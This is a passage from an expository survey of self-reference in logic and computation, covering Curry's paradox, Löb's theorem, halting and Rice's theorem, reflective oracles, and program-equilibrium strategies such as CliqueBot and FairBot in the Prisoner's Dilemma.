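Replacing "provable" with "true" in the Löb sentence gives a paradox that the logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. Let C be a sentence equivalent to "if C is true, then Santa Claus exists". If C is true, then this conditional is true too, so Santa Claus exists. That proves the conditional, which is equivalent to C, so C is true and Santa Claus exists. The same argument with "does not exist" proves that he doesn't.

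Graham Priest, in Inference (2021), finds that this argument has the same structure as Löb's. In each, we take a sentence of the form "if this sentence has property Q, then X", show that its having Q implies X, conclude that it has Q, and derive X. The arguments differ at lines 6 and 7 of Löb's proof. The rules for □ take us from □L only to □X, and to get from □X to X we must assume that PA proves □X → X. With truth, we can infer A from "A is true" for every A, so the argument needs no assumption about X and proves any X.

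Even much weaker assumptions about truth are contradictory. Halbach presents a paradox that Richard Montague found in 1963. Suppose that a property T obeys rule 1, and that the system also proves T(⌜A⌝) → A for every A. Take a sentence γ with γ ↔ ¬T(⌜γ⌝). If γ had T, then γ would hold, so it would not have T. Hence γ does not have T. But this is equivalent to γ, so the system has proved γ, and by rule 1 it also proves that γ has T, which is a contradiction. In PA, □ obeys rule 1, so if PA is consistent, there is some A for which it cannot prove □A → A. Löb's theorem determines exactly which sentences A these are.

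The standard response to Curry's paradox is to give up True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for some sentences. Tarski did so with a hierarchy of languages, each of which can describe truth only for the languages below it. Priest doubts that this fully explains the parallel. On the standard account, some instances of True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A are false, whereas all instances of □A → A are true but some lack a proof. He argues that proving something establishes it, so one would expect a good axiom system for arithmetic to prove all instances of □A → A.

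To keep Löb's theorem from making everything provable in such a system, a logician would have to reject a step of the proof. Priest considers rejecting either contraction, which allows the step from A → (A → B) to A → B, or modus ponens, which allows the step from A and A → B to B. He points to systems of arithmetic without modus ponens that prove every arithmetical truth and every instance of □A → A. These systems also prove both the Gödel sentence and its negation, but they do not prove everything. It is an open question whether they prove the Henkin sentence.

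These systems have every instance of □A → A, but they have serious drawbacks for an agent that acts on proofs. A system that proves both a sentence and its negation is unsound, and without modus ponens the agent could prove "if I do this, I win" and "I do this" but not conclude that it wins.

### The Löb sentence as a program

*Löb's Theorem*, by Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein, builds the Löb sentence the same way it builds its two-line quine. The paper uses type theory, where a statement is a type of program and a proof of it is a program of that type. A proof of A → B is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

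Suppose that Python had a function `box`, which takes the quoted text of a statement and returns the statement that it has a proof, and a function `implies`, which joins two statements. With these words in place of the paper's symbols, the construction is:

```
def lob(X):
    T = '(lambda T: implies(box(T %% repr(T)), X))(%s)'
    return implies(box(T % repr(T)), X)
```

The expression `lambda T:` creates an unnamed function, and the brackets at the end of the string apply it to whatever fills the hole `%s`. As in the quine, `T % repr(T)` fills the hole with a quoted copy of `T`. Evaluating the resulting text would give `implies(box(T % repr(T)), X)`, the statement that `lob` returns. So the statement amounts to "if this statement has a proof, then X". Without `implies` and `X`, the same construction gives the Henkin sentence.

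Replacing `box` with a function `eval` that evaluates the text gives Curry's sentence. Python must then evaluate `T % repr(T)` before it can return anything, but that text contains another call to `eval` on the same text, so the calls never end. The version with `box` halts because `box` only mentions the text and never runs it. The paper uses this difference to explain why a language can describe its own provability but not its own truth. No cleverer `eval` would avoid the endless calls, because one that made the function halt would provide a genuine Curry sentence and make the type theory inconsistent.

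In type theory, a proof of □X → X is an interpreter, because it takes the quoted text of a program and runs it. Löb's theorem therefore implies that a language in which all programs halt cannot contain an interpreter for its own programs of every type. The language Fω does have a self-interpreter, but this does not contradict the theorem because the self-interpreter has no separate quoted form for types.

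The paper has three versions of Löb's theorem in Agda, a programming language that also checks proofs. They differ in how much they assume:

- The first takes the theorem as a basic rule and shows in 12 lines that adding this rule causes no contradiction. This works for any language in which one can explain each construct without knowing the full list of constructs. A slightly larger version also proves that the language has no proof of a contradiction, and no proof of that fact.
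- The second, about a hundred lines long, assumes quines. For every property of quoted statements, the language contains a statement equivalent to the claim that it has that property itself. From this the code derives Löb's theorem.
- The third builds the quine from a function that adds a level of quotation, like Python's `repr`. The paper describes this version, and the code accompanies it separately.

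The second version effectively assumes the diagonal lemma, and its language has counterparts of the three rules for □ built in. So it proves the ten-line derivation but not what the derivation relies on. The third version supplies the missing quine, but this is awkward in typed languages. The pattern `T` is a text with a hole, and the text that fills the hole also has a hole, so writing out the type of `T` would never end. The paper solves this by hiding the type in a package and checking it when the program opens the package. Gödel numbers avoid the problem because any number can fill the hole.

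Proving the three rules for ordinary arithmetic is much more work. Bailitis and colleagues tried to shorten it by assuming that arithmetic has a formula for every function on the natural numbers. That was enough to prove the diagonal lemma, Tarski's theorem and Gödel's first theorem, but not Löb's theorem. The assumption lets PA prove what the successor of each particular number is, such as that the successor of 5 is 6, but not the general fact that adding 1 to any number gives its successor. Rule 3 needs such general facts because PA has to prove a statement about all proofs at once.

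Löb's theorem has a short proof once the rules are in place. Bailitis and colleagues added it to an existing computer-checked proof of Gödel's theorems in about 100 lines. Coquand (2026) needed around 50,000 lines, all written by the AI model Claude, to prove Gödel's second theorem from scratch in Agda for Basic Recursive Arithmetic. Löb's theorem also holds in systems weaker than PA. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of it for a wide class of systems, including a fragment of PA that allows induction only for simple formulas.

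### Can the whole proof quote itself?

Many readers find the sentence L the strangest part of Löb's proof. In November 2022, in the post *Open technical problem*, Critch asked for a proof without it. He wanted the whole proof to refer to itself, as a quine does. Roughly, the first line would be "this very proof is a proof of X". □X would follow from that line, and X would follow from □X and □X → X.

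Critch's reason was that people are used to self-referential documents, such as bylaws, but seldom meet a self-referential sentence. He hoped a more intuitive proof would help them see how agents can reason about each other without simulating each other. He knew that self-referential proofs of this kind exist, because one can construct them with Löb's theorem. But a proof that relied on the usual proof of Löb's theorem would not count, since readers would have to understand the usual proof first.

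Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has studied formal agents, replied that the usual proof already does what Critch wanted. He compared it to the Y combinator, the standard device for recursion in the lambda calculus, which is a minimal programming language made up entirely of functions. These functions have no names, so none of them can call itself by name. Instead, take any function f, and let g be the function that takes an input s and returns f(s(s)). Applying g to itself gives

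> g(g) = f(g(g))

so g(g) is a fixed point of f. Löb's proof does the same with quotation added. Here f is the proof of □X → X, a program that turns a quoted proof of X into an actual one. Let g be the program that takes a quoted program s, forms the quoted text of s applied to its own quotation, and passes this text to f. Then

> g("g") = f("g("g")")

so f receives the quoted text of the whole proof. In the ten-line derivation, line 7 corresponds to g, line 9 to its quotation, and line 10 to applying one to the other. This is quining, and L is the statement that g proves. A program that takes its own quotation as input needs a type that refers to itself, so L is hard to avoid.

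Soares also objected to the first step of Critch's outline. If the proof checked itself line by line, it would need at least one line for each of its lines and a few more to finish, so it could never be finite. It could refer to a different proof of the same conclusion, but that other proof would have to come from Löb's theorem or something equivalent.

Critch agreed that he would need the diagonal lemma or similar machinery, but thought he could apply it to a proof instead of a sentence. He expected to agree with sceptics that the result was harder and less efficient than the usual proof, but thought it would still be worth having for people, such as lawyers, who are used to self-referential documents. When a commenter suggested that Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein had already solved the problem, he answered that their proof still uses the self-referential sentence.

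So the two men disagreed less about the mathematics than about whether another presentation would be clearer. Soares asked what Critch's proof would look like as a function in the lambda calculus, which has no quotation to keep track of. He expected any solution to yield a new device for recursion in the lambda calculus, and suggested looking for that device first. Critch chose to keep working on his own approach.

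## Programs that try to predict themselves

A program that has its own source code can try to predict what it will do. Some programs can do this easily. If a program's only output command is `print(0)`, it can find that command in its text and conclude that it will print nothing except 0. But no method of prediction works for every program, because a programmer can write a program that applies the method to its own text and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

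### The contrarian program

Suppose someone has written a Python function `halts`, which takes the text of a program and returns `True` if the program eventually stops and `False` if it runs forever. The `exec` template then gives this program:

```
s = 'me = "s = %r; exec(s)" % s\nwhile halts(me): pass'; exec(s)
```

To be complete, the string would also have to contain the definition of `halts`. The loop repeats as long as `halts` returns `True` for the program's own text. So if `halts(me)` returns `True`, the program runs forever, and if it returns `False`, the program stops. Both answers are wrong, so no program can decide halting, that is, always finish with the correct answer about whether a given program halts. Alan Turing first proved this in 1936, before Kleene published the recursion theorem.

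The course text *The Recursion Theorem* uses a contrarian Turing machine to show that no program decides whether a machine accepts a given input. Lecture slides with the same title reduce the argument to the equation N(⟨N⟩) = ¬N(⟨N⟩), where N is the contrarian and ⟨N⟩ is its description. The slides add that this equation is not a contradiction if N never halts. But a decider always halts, so a contrarian that queries one also halts, and the equation is then contradictory.

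The contradiction requires a program that has its own text, a step that reverses an answer, and a predictor that is always right. Kleene's construction provides the program's text without assuming anything about predictors, and reversing an answer takes one line of code, so the predictor cannot exist.

When someone proposes an actual function H as a halting predictor, the contrarian for H is an ordinary program with a definite behaviour. If H returns an answer about the contrarian, the answer is wrong. If H runs forever on it, the contrarian also runs forever, because it cannot continue until H returns. Anyone who knows that H never gives a wrong answer can therefore conclude that the contrarian runs forever, although H never returns that answer. A programmer can add the missing answer to H as a special case, but the new function has its own contrarian, with different source code.

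Gödel's theorem follows if H searches for a proof in PA that the program halts or a proof that it doesn't. If PA is sound, the search finds neither, so the contrarian runs forever, and PA cannot prove this.

### Rice's theorem

A program that does the opposite of what is predicted can defeat predictions about many properties besides halting. In 1953 the logician Henry Rice published a general theorem that no program can decide any non-trivial property of behaviour. A property of behaviour depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

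Suppose that D decides such a property, that program a has it, and that program b lacks it. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e that obtains its own text and runs D on it. If D answers that e has the property, e runs b on its input and therefore lacks the property. Otherwise, e runs a and therefore has it, so D is wrong in both cases. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (Yanofsky, 2003) derives the theorem from Rogers's version of the recursion theorem. Given D, a computable transformation could send every program with the property to b and every program without it to a. This would change the behaviour of every program, but Rogers's theorem guarantees that any computable transformation leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged.

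Whether a program ever prints "cooperate" is a property of its behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no program can decide it for all programs. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "cooperate", which a simple search can decide. It also doesn't apply to whether a program stops within 1,000 steps, because a fast and a slow program can have the same outputs. Running the program for 1,000 steps decides that question. The theorem rules out a predictor that is right about all programs, but a predictor could still be right about nearly every program anyone cares about.

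Self-reference can also be used to prove limits that Rice's theorem does not cover. A program is minimal if no shorter program behaves the same way, so minimality depends on length as well as behaviour. The slides include a proof, credited to Sipser, that no program can list all the minimal programs. If one could, we could write a program C that obtains its own text, goes through the list until it finds a program longer than C, and then behaves like that program. C would be a shorter program with the same behaviour, so the program it found would not be minimal. C uses its text only to measure its own length, and it imitates another program instead of doing the opposite of a prediction.

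### Simulating oneself

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it. A contrarian that uses this method contradicts nothing, because it never gets as far as doing the opposite. This program runs its own text:

```
s = 'me = "s = %r; exec(s)" % s; exec(me)'; exec(s)
```

Running `me` builds the text again and runs it, and this repeats. In practice, Python stops with an error when the runs are nested too deeply, but on an idealised computer with unlimited memory the program continues forever. Any command after `exec(me)` would never run.

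In general, a program that simulates its whole run before giving an answer never finishes, provided each simulated step takes at least one real step. Suppose it did finish, after n steps. Simulating all n steps would take at least n steps, and giving the answer would take at least one more, so the run would last at least n + 1 steps, which contradicts the assumption that it lasted n.

Limiting the simulation makes the program halt. Suppose the program builds its own text, simulates the first T steps of its run, and then answers. Because it answers only after finishing the simulation, the answer comes after more than T steps. The simulation therefore stops before it reaches the answer, and its result is "still running" however large T is.

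Suppose that a program needs 1,000 steps to build its text and 10 steps to simulate one, and that T is a million. The program finishes after about 10,001,000 steps and has simulated slightly less than a tenth of its run. Most of the simulated steps are themselves simulation, because the simulated copy builds its text in 1,000 steps and uses the other 999,000 to simulate 99,900 steps of a second copy. The second copy simulates 9,890 steps of a third, and the third simulates 889 steps of a fourth, which are too few for the fourth to finish building its text.

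A contrarian with a limit might print the opposite of whatever the simulation prints, and 0 if the simulation prints nothing. It always prints 0. Any other program can determine this by simulating it for 10,001,000 steps. The contrarian itself could determine it by analyzing its own text, as in the paragraph above, but not by running itself.

Reasoning about a program is sometimes faster than simulating it, but not always. Suppose a predictor could always determine what a program prints within its first T steps, using far fewer than T steps itself. A contrarian program could run the predictor on itself, print the opposite of the prediction, and finish before step T, making the prediction wrong. A correct predictor must therefore take roughly T steps or more on the contrarian built from it. Two programs that simulate each other have the same problem as one that simulates itself.

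### The common pattern

In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere showed that many arguments about self-reference are instances of one theorem. Yanofsky restates it with sets and functions. Take a list of functions that all have the same inputs and possible values, with one function for every input. Write f(t, u) for the value that function u gives on input t. Also take a transformation α of the values, and define

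> g(t) = α(f(t, t))

If g is itself on the list, say as function u, then g(t) = f(t, u) for every t. Setting t = u gives

> f(u, u) = g(u) = α(f(u, u))

so f(u, u) is a fixed point of α. In one direction, then, a list that contains g gives every α a fixed point. In the other, if α has no fixed point, g is not on the list. The term f(t, t), which applies t to itself, plays the part of the quining step s(y, y).

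The first example is Georg Cantor's theorem that no list contains every subset of the natural numbers. Each subset corresponds to a function that returns yes or no for every number. Let f be any list of such functions, let α swap yes and no, and let g(n) be α applied to the nth function's value at n. Since α has no fixed point, g differs from the nth function at n, so g is not on the list. The same argument works for any set of inputs and any set of two or more values, because some transformation of those values always lacks a fixed point.

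Now suppose that a program f(t, u) always halts, and that every computable function with a value for every input t is f(t, u) for some fixed u. Let α be the function that adds 1. Then f(t, t) + 1 is computable and always has a value, but it differs from f(t, u) at t = u for every u, so no such program f exists. If a program could decide halting, we could write f. It would check whether program u halts on t, run it if so, and output 0 if not. This proves again that no program decides halting, this time without giving any program in the proof its own source code.

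The opposite direction gives Rogers's theorem and the diagonal lemma. Here the list does contain g, because arithmetic can express it or a program can compute it, so α must have a fixed point. A program can reverse its own answer, but even this α has a fixed point, because a program may also run forever without answering. Swapping yes and no leaves "runs forever" unchanged, and this is the fixed point that the self-simulating contrarian reaches. A decider always answers, which rules out that fixed point.

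| Possible values | Transformation | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no | Swap them | None |
| Yes, no, no answer | Swap yes and no | No answer |
| Sentences, counting provably equivalent ones as the same | Replace A with "A is not provable" | The Gödel sentence |
| Probabilities from 0 to 1 | Replace p with 1 − p | 1/2 |

Yanofsky concludes that the paradoxes are really limitations, each proving that some system cannot fully describe its own properties, and that a contradiction appears only if one assumes it can. He includes the halting problem and Tarski's theorem, but says that paradoxes of Curry's type still puzzle him. He also questions how much depends on self-reference. The function g only has to differ from each function on the list at one input, and the value changed there need not be f(u, u). Any choice of inputs works if each function is assigned a different one.

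In *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, Roberts finds that Lawvere's proof of the fixed-point theorem uses the step from t to the pair (t, t), but never the ability to recover one member of a pair and discard the other. The proof therefore works in settings that allow copying but not deletion.

### Oracles that may randomise

The last row of the table suggests a way to make predictions about programs that use those predictions. In *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), the predictor is an oracle that gives information about probabilities and sometimes answers at random. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query while it runs, even if no program could compute the answers.

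A program with an oracle that decides halting for ordinary programs still could not decide halting for all programs that use the oracle. The post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* repeats the contrarian argument for these programs. If one of them could decide halting for all of them, another could apply the same method to itself, halt if the result is "runs forever", and run forever if the result is "halts". A stronger oracle could decide halting for these programs, but programs using the stronger oracle could not decide halting for all programs that use it.

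A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that query the same oracle. Let M be a program that can flip coins and query the oracle, and that always outputs 0 or 1. (It may run forever with probability 0.) A query consists of M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle O is reflective if it obeys two rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O(M, p) is always 1.
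- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O(M, p) is always 0.

If the probability equals p, the oracle may give either answer, or pick one at random with any odds. It makes a fresh random choice for each query, even if a program repeats the same query.

The contrarian obtains its own code M by quining, queries O(M, 1/2), and outputs the opposite. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. There are three cases:

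1. If 1 − x is greater than 1/2, the first rule requires x = 1. But then 1 − x is 0.
2. If 1 − x is less than 1/2, the second rule requires x = 0. But then 1 − x is 1.
3. If 1 − x is exactly 1/2, neither rule applies, and x = 1/2.

Only the third case is consistent. The oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and so does the contrarian. If the contrarian uses the threshold 0.3 instead, then by the same reasoning it outputs 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7.

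The contrarian still contradicts every answer it receives. But the oracle only has to be right about a probability, and no single answer reveals what the contrarian will output. Other programs can find the probability to any precision by repeating the query with different thresholds, halving the possible range each time. They cannot test whether the probability is exactly 1/2, because the oracle may answer randomly at that threshold.

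The rules don't always determine how a program behaves. If M outputs the answer it gets from O(M, 1/2), the probability x that M outputs 1 can be 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the reflective oracle. Löb's theorem settles the similar case of the Henkin sentence, which asserts its own provability, by showing that it is provable, but no such result determines x.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single reflective oracle exists for all programs at once. Given any assignment of probabilities to answers and outputs, the rules and the programs determine which assignments are allowed in response. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then shows that some assignment is among its own responses. The proof depends on letting the oracle randomise. For the contrarian, the required answer jumps from 1 to 0 as x passes 1/2, and a fixed point exists only because every probability is allowed at 1/2.

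They also use the oracle to define agents. Take an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, whose utilities u₀ and u₁ lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that works out the consequences of both actions and outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. E's overall probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, so the agent can query O(E, 1/2) and use the answer as its action. This works even if the agent's surroundings contain other such agents, because each of them makes one query instead of simulating the rest.

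The resulting behaviour is always a Nash equilibrium, which means that no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, both agents choose heads half the time. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. In games with several equilibria, the agents coordinate because they share an oracle, but the definition doesn't specify which oracle they should share.

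### The cost in computability

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If a program could compute the oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3, the contrarian could use it to calculate the probability for its own query instead of making the query, and then do the opposite of the likelier answer. This involves no randomness, so the contrarian's output would be certain, and the oracle's answer would have to be certain too. A precision of 1/3 is enough to tell a probability of 0 from 1, so the contrarian would do the opposite of the oracle's answer and make it wrong.

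Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit-computable. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right probability for every query, but there is no general way to tell how close the current estimate is. Their method constructs partial oracles, which at stage k assign the first k queries probabilities in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It checks each partial oracle against the rules by running the programs involved for k steps. If a partial oracle has no acceptable continuation, the method goes back and tries another.

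Halting is also limit-computable, because a procedure can guess that a program runs forever and change the guess if it stops. But a reflective oracle need not be a halting oracle. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle can assign the remaining 0.2 to either output or split it between them. It then answers as if the program output 1 with some probability between 0.3 and 0.5, so its answers need not reveal that the program may never stop. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can decide halting using whichever reflective oracle it is given. Such a program would make a limit-computable reflective oracle computable, and the contrarian from the previous argument could then be built again.

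The consistent guessing problem is a simpler version of this. Given a program that outputs yes, outputs no, or runs forever, the task is to guess its output, and any guess is acceptable if it runs forever. No program can do this for every input either, because another program can get the guess about itself and output the opposite, which makes the guess wrong. Still, the post on consistent guessing proves that the task is strictly easier than deciding halting. A commenter there adds that some reflective oracles are "low", which means that deciding halting for programs that use the oracle is no harder than for ordinary programs.

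*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, another post, describes an oracle that is less general but that a program can compute. The oracle answers correctly only about programs that use it and finish quickly enough.

### Predictors that belong to the class they predict

Reflective oracles have been most useful for the grain of truth problem, an old difficulty in game theory. Suppose each player in a long game starts with a list of strategies the others might use, and learns from their moves which ones they are using. Learning works if the real strategies are on the list. But the other players are also learning and choosing best responses, and the best response to a list of strategies is usually more complicated than anything on it. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

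Leike and colleagues used the class of all strategies that programs with a reflective oracle can compute, which contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the oracle from two possible outputs to any finite number and fills a gap in the earlier treatment of games that the players know. It also proves that players who don't know the game can use limit-computable strategies that approach best responses. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best response tends to 1. These strategies use Thompson sampling, which means picking one hypothesis at random according to the player's current beliefs and acting as if it were true. The randomness makes the players explore enough to learn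 the game.

Sequence prediction has a similar difficulty. Ray Solomonoff's method, from the 1960s, predicts the next bit of a sequence by combining all computable hypotheses and giving simpler ones more weight. The combination is not computable, so the predictor falls outside the class it was designed to predict. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a version in which the predictor belongs to its own class, so other hypotheses can use its forecasts. This predictor learns patterns that cover only part of a sequence, such as every second bit repeating the one before, even if the other bits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this pattern, although a rescaled version succeeds. Kusum also constructs an optimal predictor whose forecasts can be used to compute every hypothesis in the class and nothing outside it.

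The oracle makes a difference when a source is built to contradict its predictor. An ordinary computable predictor that always names one bit is wrong every time if the source outputs the other bit. If the source instead queries a reflective oracle and outputs the bit to which Kusum's predictor assigns the lower probability, then the source is in the predictor's class. Kusum's results limit the predictor's total loss relative to any source in that class, and each time the predictor favours one bit, it adds at least a fixed amount to that loss. So with probability 1 it favours a bit only finitely often, and after the last time its forecast is always exactly 50–50.

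Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that plans using Solomonoff's method, treats its actions as inputs to the world and does not predict them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions together with their observations. A reflective oracle keeps those predictions consistent when several agents predict each other. An agent that predicts its own actions in this way can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

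Wyeth (2025) finds in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that self-prediction can make an agent of this kind too cautious. Suppose the agent wants to reach another island and can easily swim there, but could also let itself drown once it is in the water. If it plans one action at a time and doubts that it will choose to swim, it may never jump in and find out. Planning the whole sequence at once would remove the doubt, but the agent would then ignore the possibility that something interferes with its later actions.

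Wyeth also asks what happens if the agent reads its own source code. Presumably it becomes almost certain of its decision but must still evaluate the actions it expects not to take. Its predictor never gives any finite history a probability of exactly zero, so these evaluations are still defined. Wyeth leaves open whether they stay sensible as the probabilities approach zero.

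## Comparing and simulating source code in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Reflective oracles let programs predict each other, but no computer can run one. Ordinary programs have only each other's source code, and they can either compare it with their own or run it. Game theorists have mostly studied these two methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players end up worse off because each does what is best for itself.

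### The game and its program version

Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. They play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Oesterheld uses these payoffs, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Both players then get 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

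In the program game, players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs its player's action. The payoffs come from the same table. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) add two conditions in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*: every program must halt against every other, and players may submit programs that ignore their input and always act the same way.

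A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player could get more by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Two constant defectors are a program equilibrium, because nobody can get more than 1 against a constant defector. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium outcome, but it is no longer the only one.

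### CliqueBot

The simplest program that achieves cooperation compares its opponent's source code with its own, cooperating if the two are identical and defecting otherwise. McAfee published this idea in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and both used quining to give the program its own text. Rubinstein presented the idea again in 1998, and Tennenholtz did so in the 2004 paper that introduced program equilibrium. Later authors named the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to it.

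With the `exec` template, CliqueBot takes one line of 79 characters:

```
s = 'me = "s = %r; exec(s)" % s; print("C" if input() == me else "D")'; exec(s)
```

It reads the opponent's text, compares it with `me`, and prints `C` for cooperate or `D` for defect. Four matches give these results, with CliqueBot's payoff first:

| Opponent | CliqueBot prints | Opponent prints | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
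| CliqueBot | C | C | 3, 3 |
| `print("D")` | D | D | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot with an extra space before `print` | D | D | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot with an extra space before the last `exec(s)` | D | C | 4, 0 |

The effect of an extra space depends on its position. An extra space before `print` is part of the stored string, so the altered program still builds its own text correctly. It is a working CliqueBot, but its text differs from the original's, so the two programs defect against each other. An extra space before the last `exec(s)` is outside the string. The altered program still builds the text with a single space there, so `me` is the original's text instead of its own. It therefore cooperates with the original, which defects, and it would defect against an exact copy of itself.

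Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. If one player submits CliqueBot, the other earns 3 by submitting the same text. Any other text, whatever it does, makes CliqueBot defect, and no program can earn more than 1 against a defection. CliqueBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, since it cooperates only with its copies.

Tennenholtz used the same idea to prove a folk theorem, meaning a result that a wide range of payoffs can occur in equilibrium. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Any payoffs that the players could get by acting independently, possibly at random, occur in some program equilibrium if each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's minimax payoff is 1.

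For example, suppose one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time. Their average payoffs are 1.5 and 3.5. Two programs that contain each other's text can enforce this: each follows its assigned strategy if the other program's text is what it expects, and defects otherwise. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, so even this lopsided arrangement is an equilibrium. The theorem gives no reason to expect one of these equilibria over another.

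Cooperation between CliqueBots is brittle because both players must submit the same text, and the rules of the game don't specify what that text is. Each way of writing the program creates a separate clique. Cooper and colleagues imagine someone from another community who writes a slightly different version. The two programs defect against each other, although the people who wrote them wanted the same thing. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for refusing to cooperate with an equivalent program in another format or language.

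Comparing behaviour instead of text would solve this, but by Rice's theorem no program can do that in general. In 2013 a participant in a programming tournament suggested comparing only the first 117 characters, so that programs with different endings could cooperate. Another participant objected that someone might copy those characters and use a feature of the language to change what the copied code does. Duclaux and colleagues mention a different approach, in which each program receives only a number measuring how similar the two programs are. A player can then decide how much difference to tolerate.

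### Running the opponent

A program that runs its opponent responds to what the opponent does, however its author wrote it. The simplest version copies the opponent's move. In the code below, Python functions stand in for source code:

```
def fairbot(opponent):
    return opponent(fairbot)
```

This program cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. Against a copy of itself, it never finishes, because the two programs keep running each other.

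Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this by giving the program a small chance ε of cooperating outright. With ε = 0.05, the program is:

```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return 'C'
    return opponent(fairbot)
```

He calls it ε-grounded FairBot. A participant in the 2013 tournament had already posted the same design under the name MimicBot.

When two copies meet, each call ends the chain with probability 0.05 and otherwise makes one more call. Let N be the average number of calls in a chain, including the first. Then N = 1 + 0.95N, so N = 20. Each player's program starts its own chain, so a match averages 40 calls. A chain lasts longer than 100 calls about 0.6% of the time. Whatever the chain's length, the last call returns `C` and every earlier call passes that answer on, so both programs cooperate.

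Against a constant defector, FairBot cooperates 5% of the time and otherwise copies the defection. The defector averages 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, slightly more than the 1 it would get from another defector but much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. FairBot averages 0.95.

An opponent that cooperates only some of the time doesn't do better than 3 either. Suppose it cooperates with probability q when it faces FairBot. The simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability q. FairBot therefore cooperates with probability p = 0.05 + 0.95q. In the payoff table, FairBot's cooperation always adds 3 to the opponent's payoff, and the opponent's own cooperation always costs it 1. Starting from 1 for mutual defection, the opponent's average payoff is

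> 1 + 3p − q = 1.15 + 1.85q

The payoff is highest at q = 1, where it equals 3. So cooperating is the best response, and two FairBots are in equilibrium. For general ε, the payoff is 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q, which does not fall as q rises if ε is at most 2/3, the bound Oesterheld gives.

The argument uses only the opponent's behaviour, so two versions of FairBot cooperate even if they are written differently or use different values of ε. Oesterheld also proved that FairBot cooperates with several programs that search for proofs instead of running their opponents, provided ε is small enough for the strictest of them.

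A smaller ε reduces what defectors gain but makes the program run longer. With ε = 0.001, the defector's advantage over mutual defection falls from 0.15 to 0.003, while a chain between two copies takes 1,000 calls on average. The blog post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times as a weakness of the method. FairBot also gets only 3 against constant cooperators, when it could get 4 by defecting.

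Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost call corresponds to the first round and each outer call to a later one. He turns strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs in the same way and proves that the programs inherit properties of the original strategies.

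### More than two players

With three players, a program has two opponents to run, so the calls can multiply. If each call stops with probability ε = 0.05 and otherwise runs both other programs, it makes 1.9 further calls on average, and the whole process finishes with probability only 1/19. For it to finish with probability 1, ε must be at least 1/2.

Running one opponent chosen at random keeps the calls from multiplying, but Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which that doesn't work. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can do nothing or transfer 3 points between players 2 and 3, in either direction. If players 2 and 3 both cooperate and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6.

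If player 2 defects and the others do not react, player 2 gets 11 points. To make defecting unprofitable for player 2, player 3 must defect in response and player 1 must take 3 points from player 2, which leaves player 2 with 5. Player 1 therefore needs to find out who defected first. If it simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or is punishing player 3.

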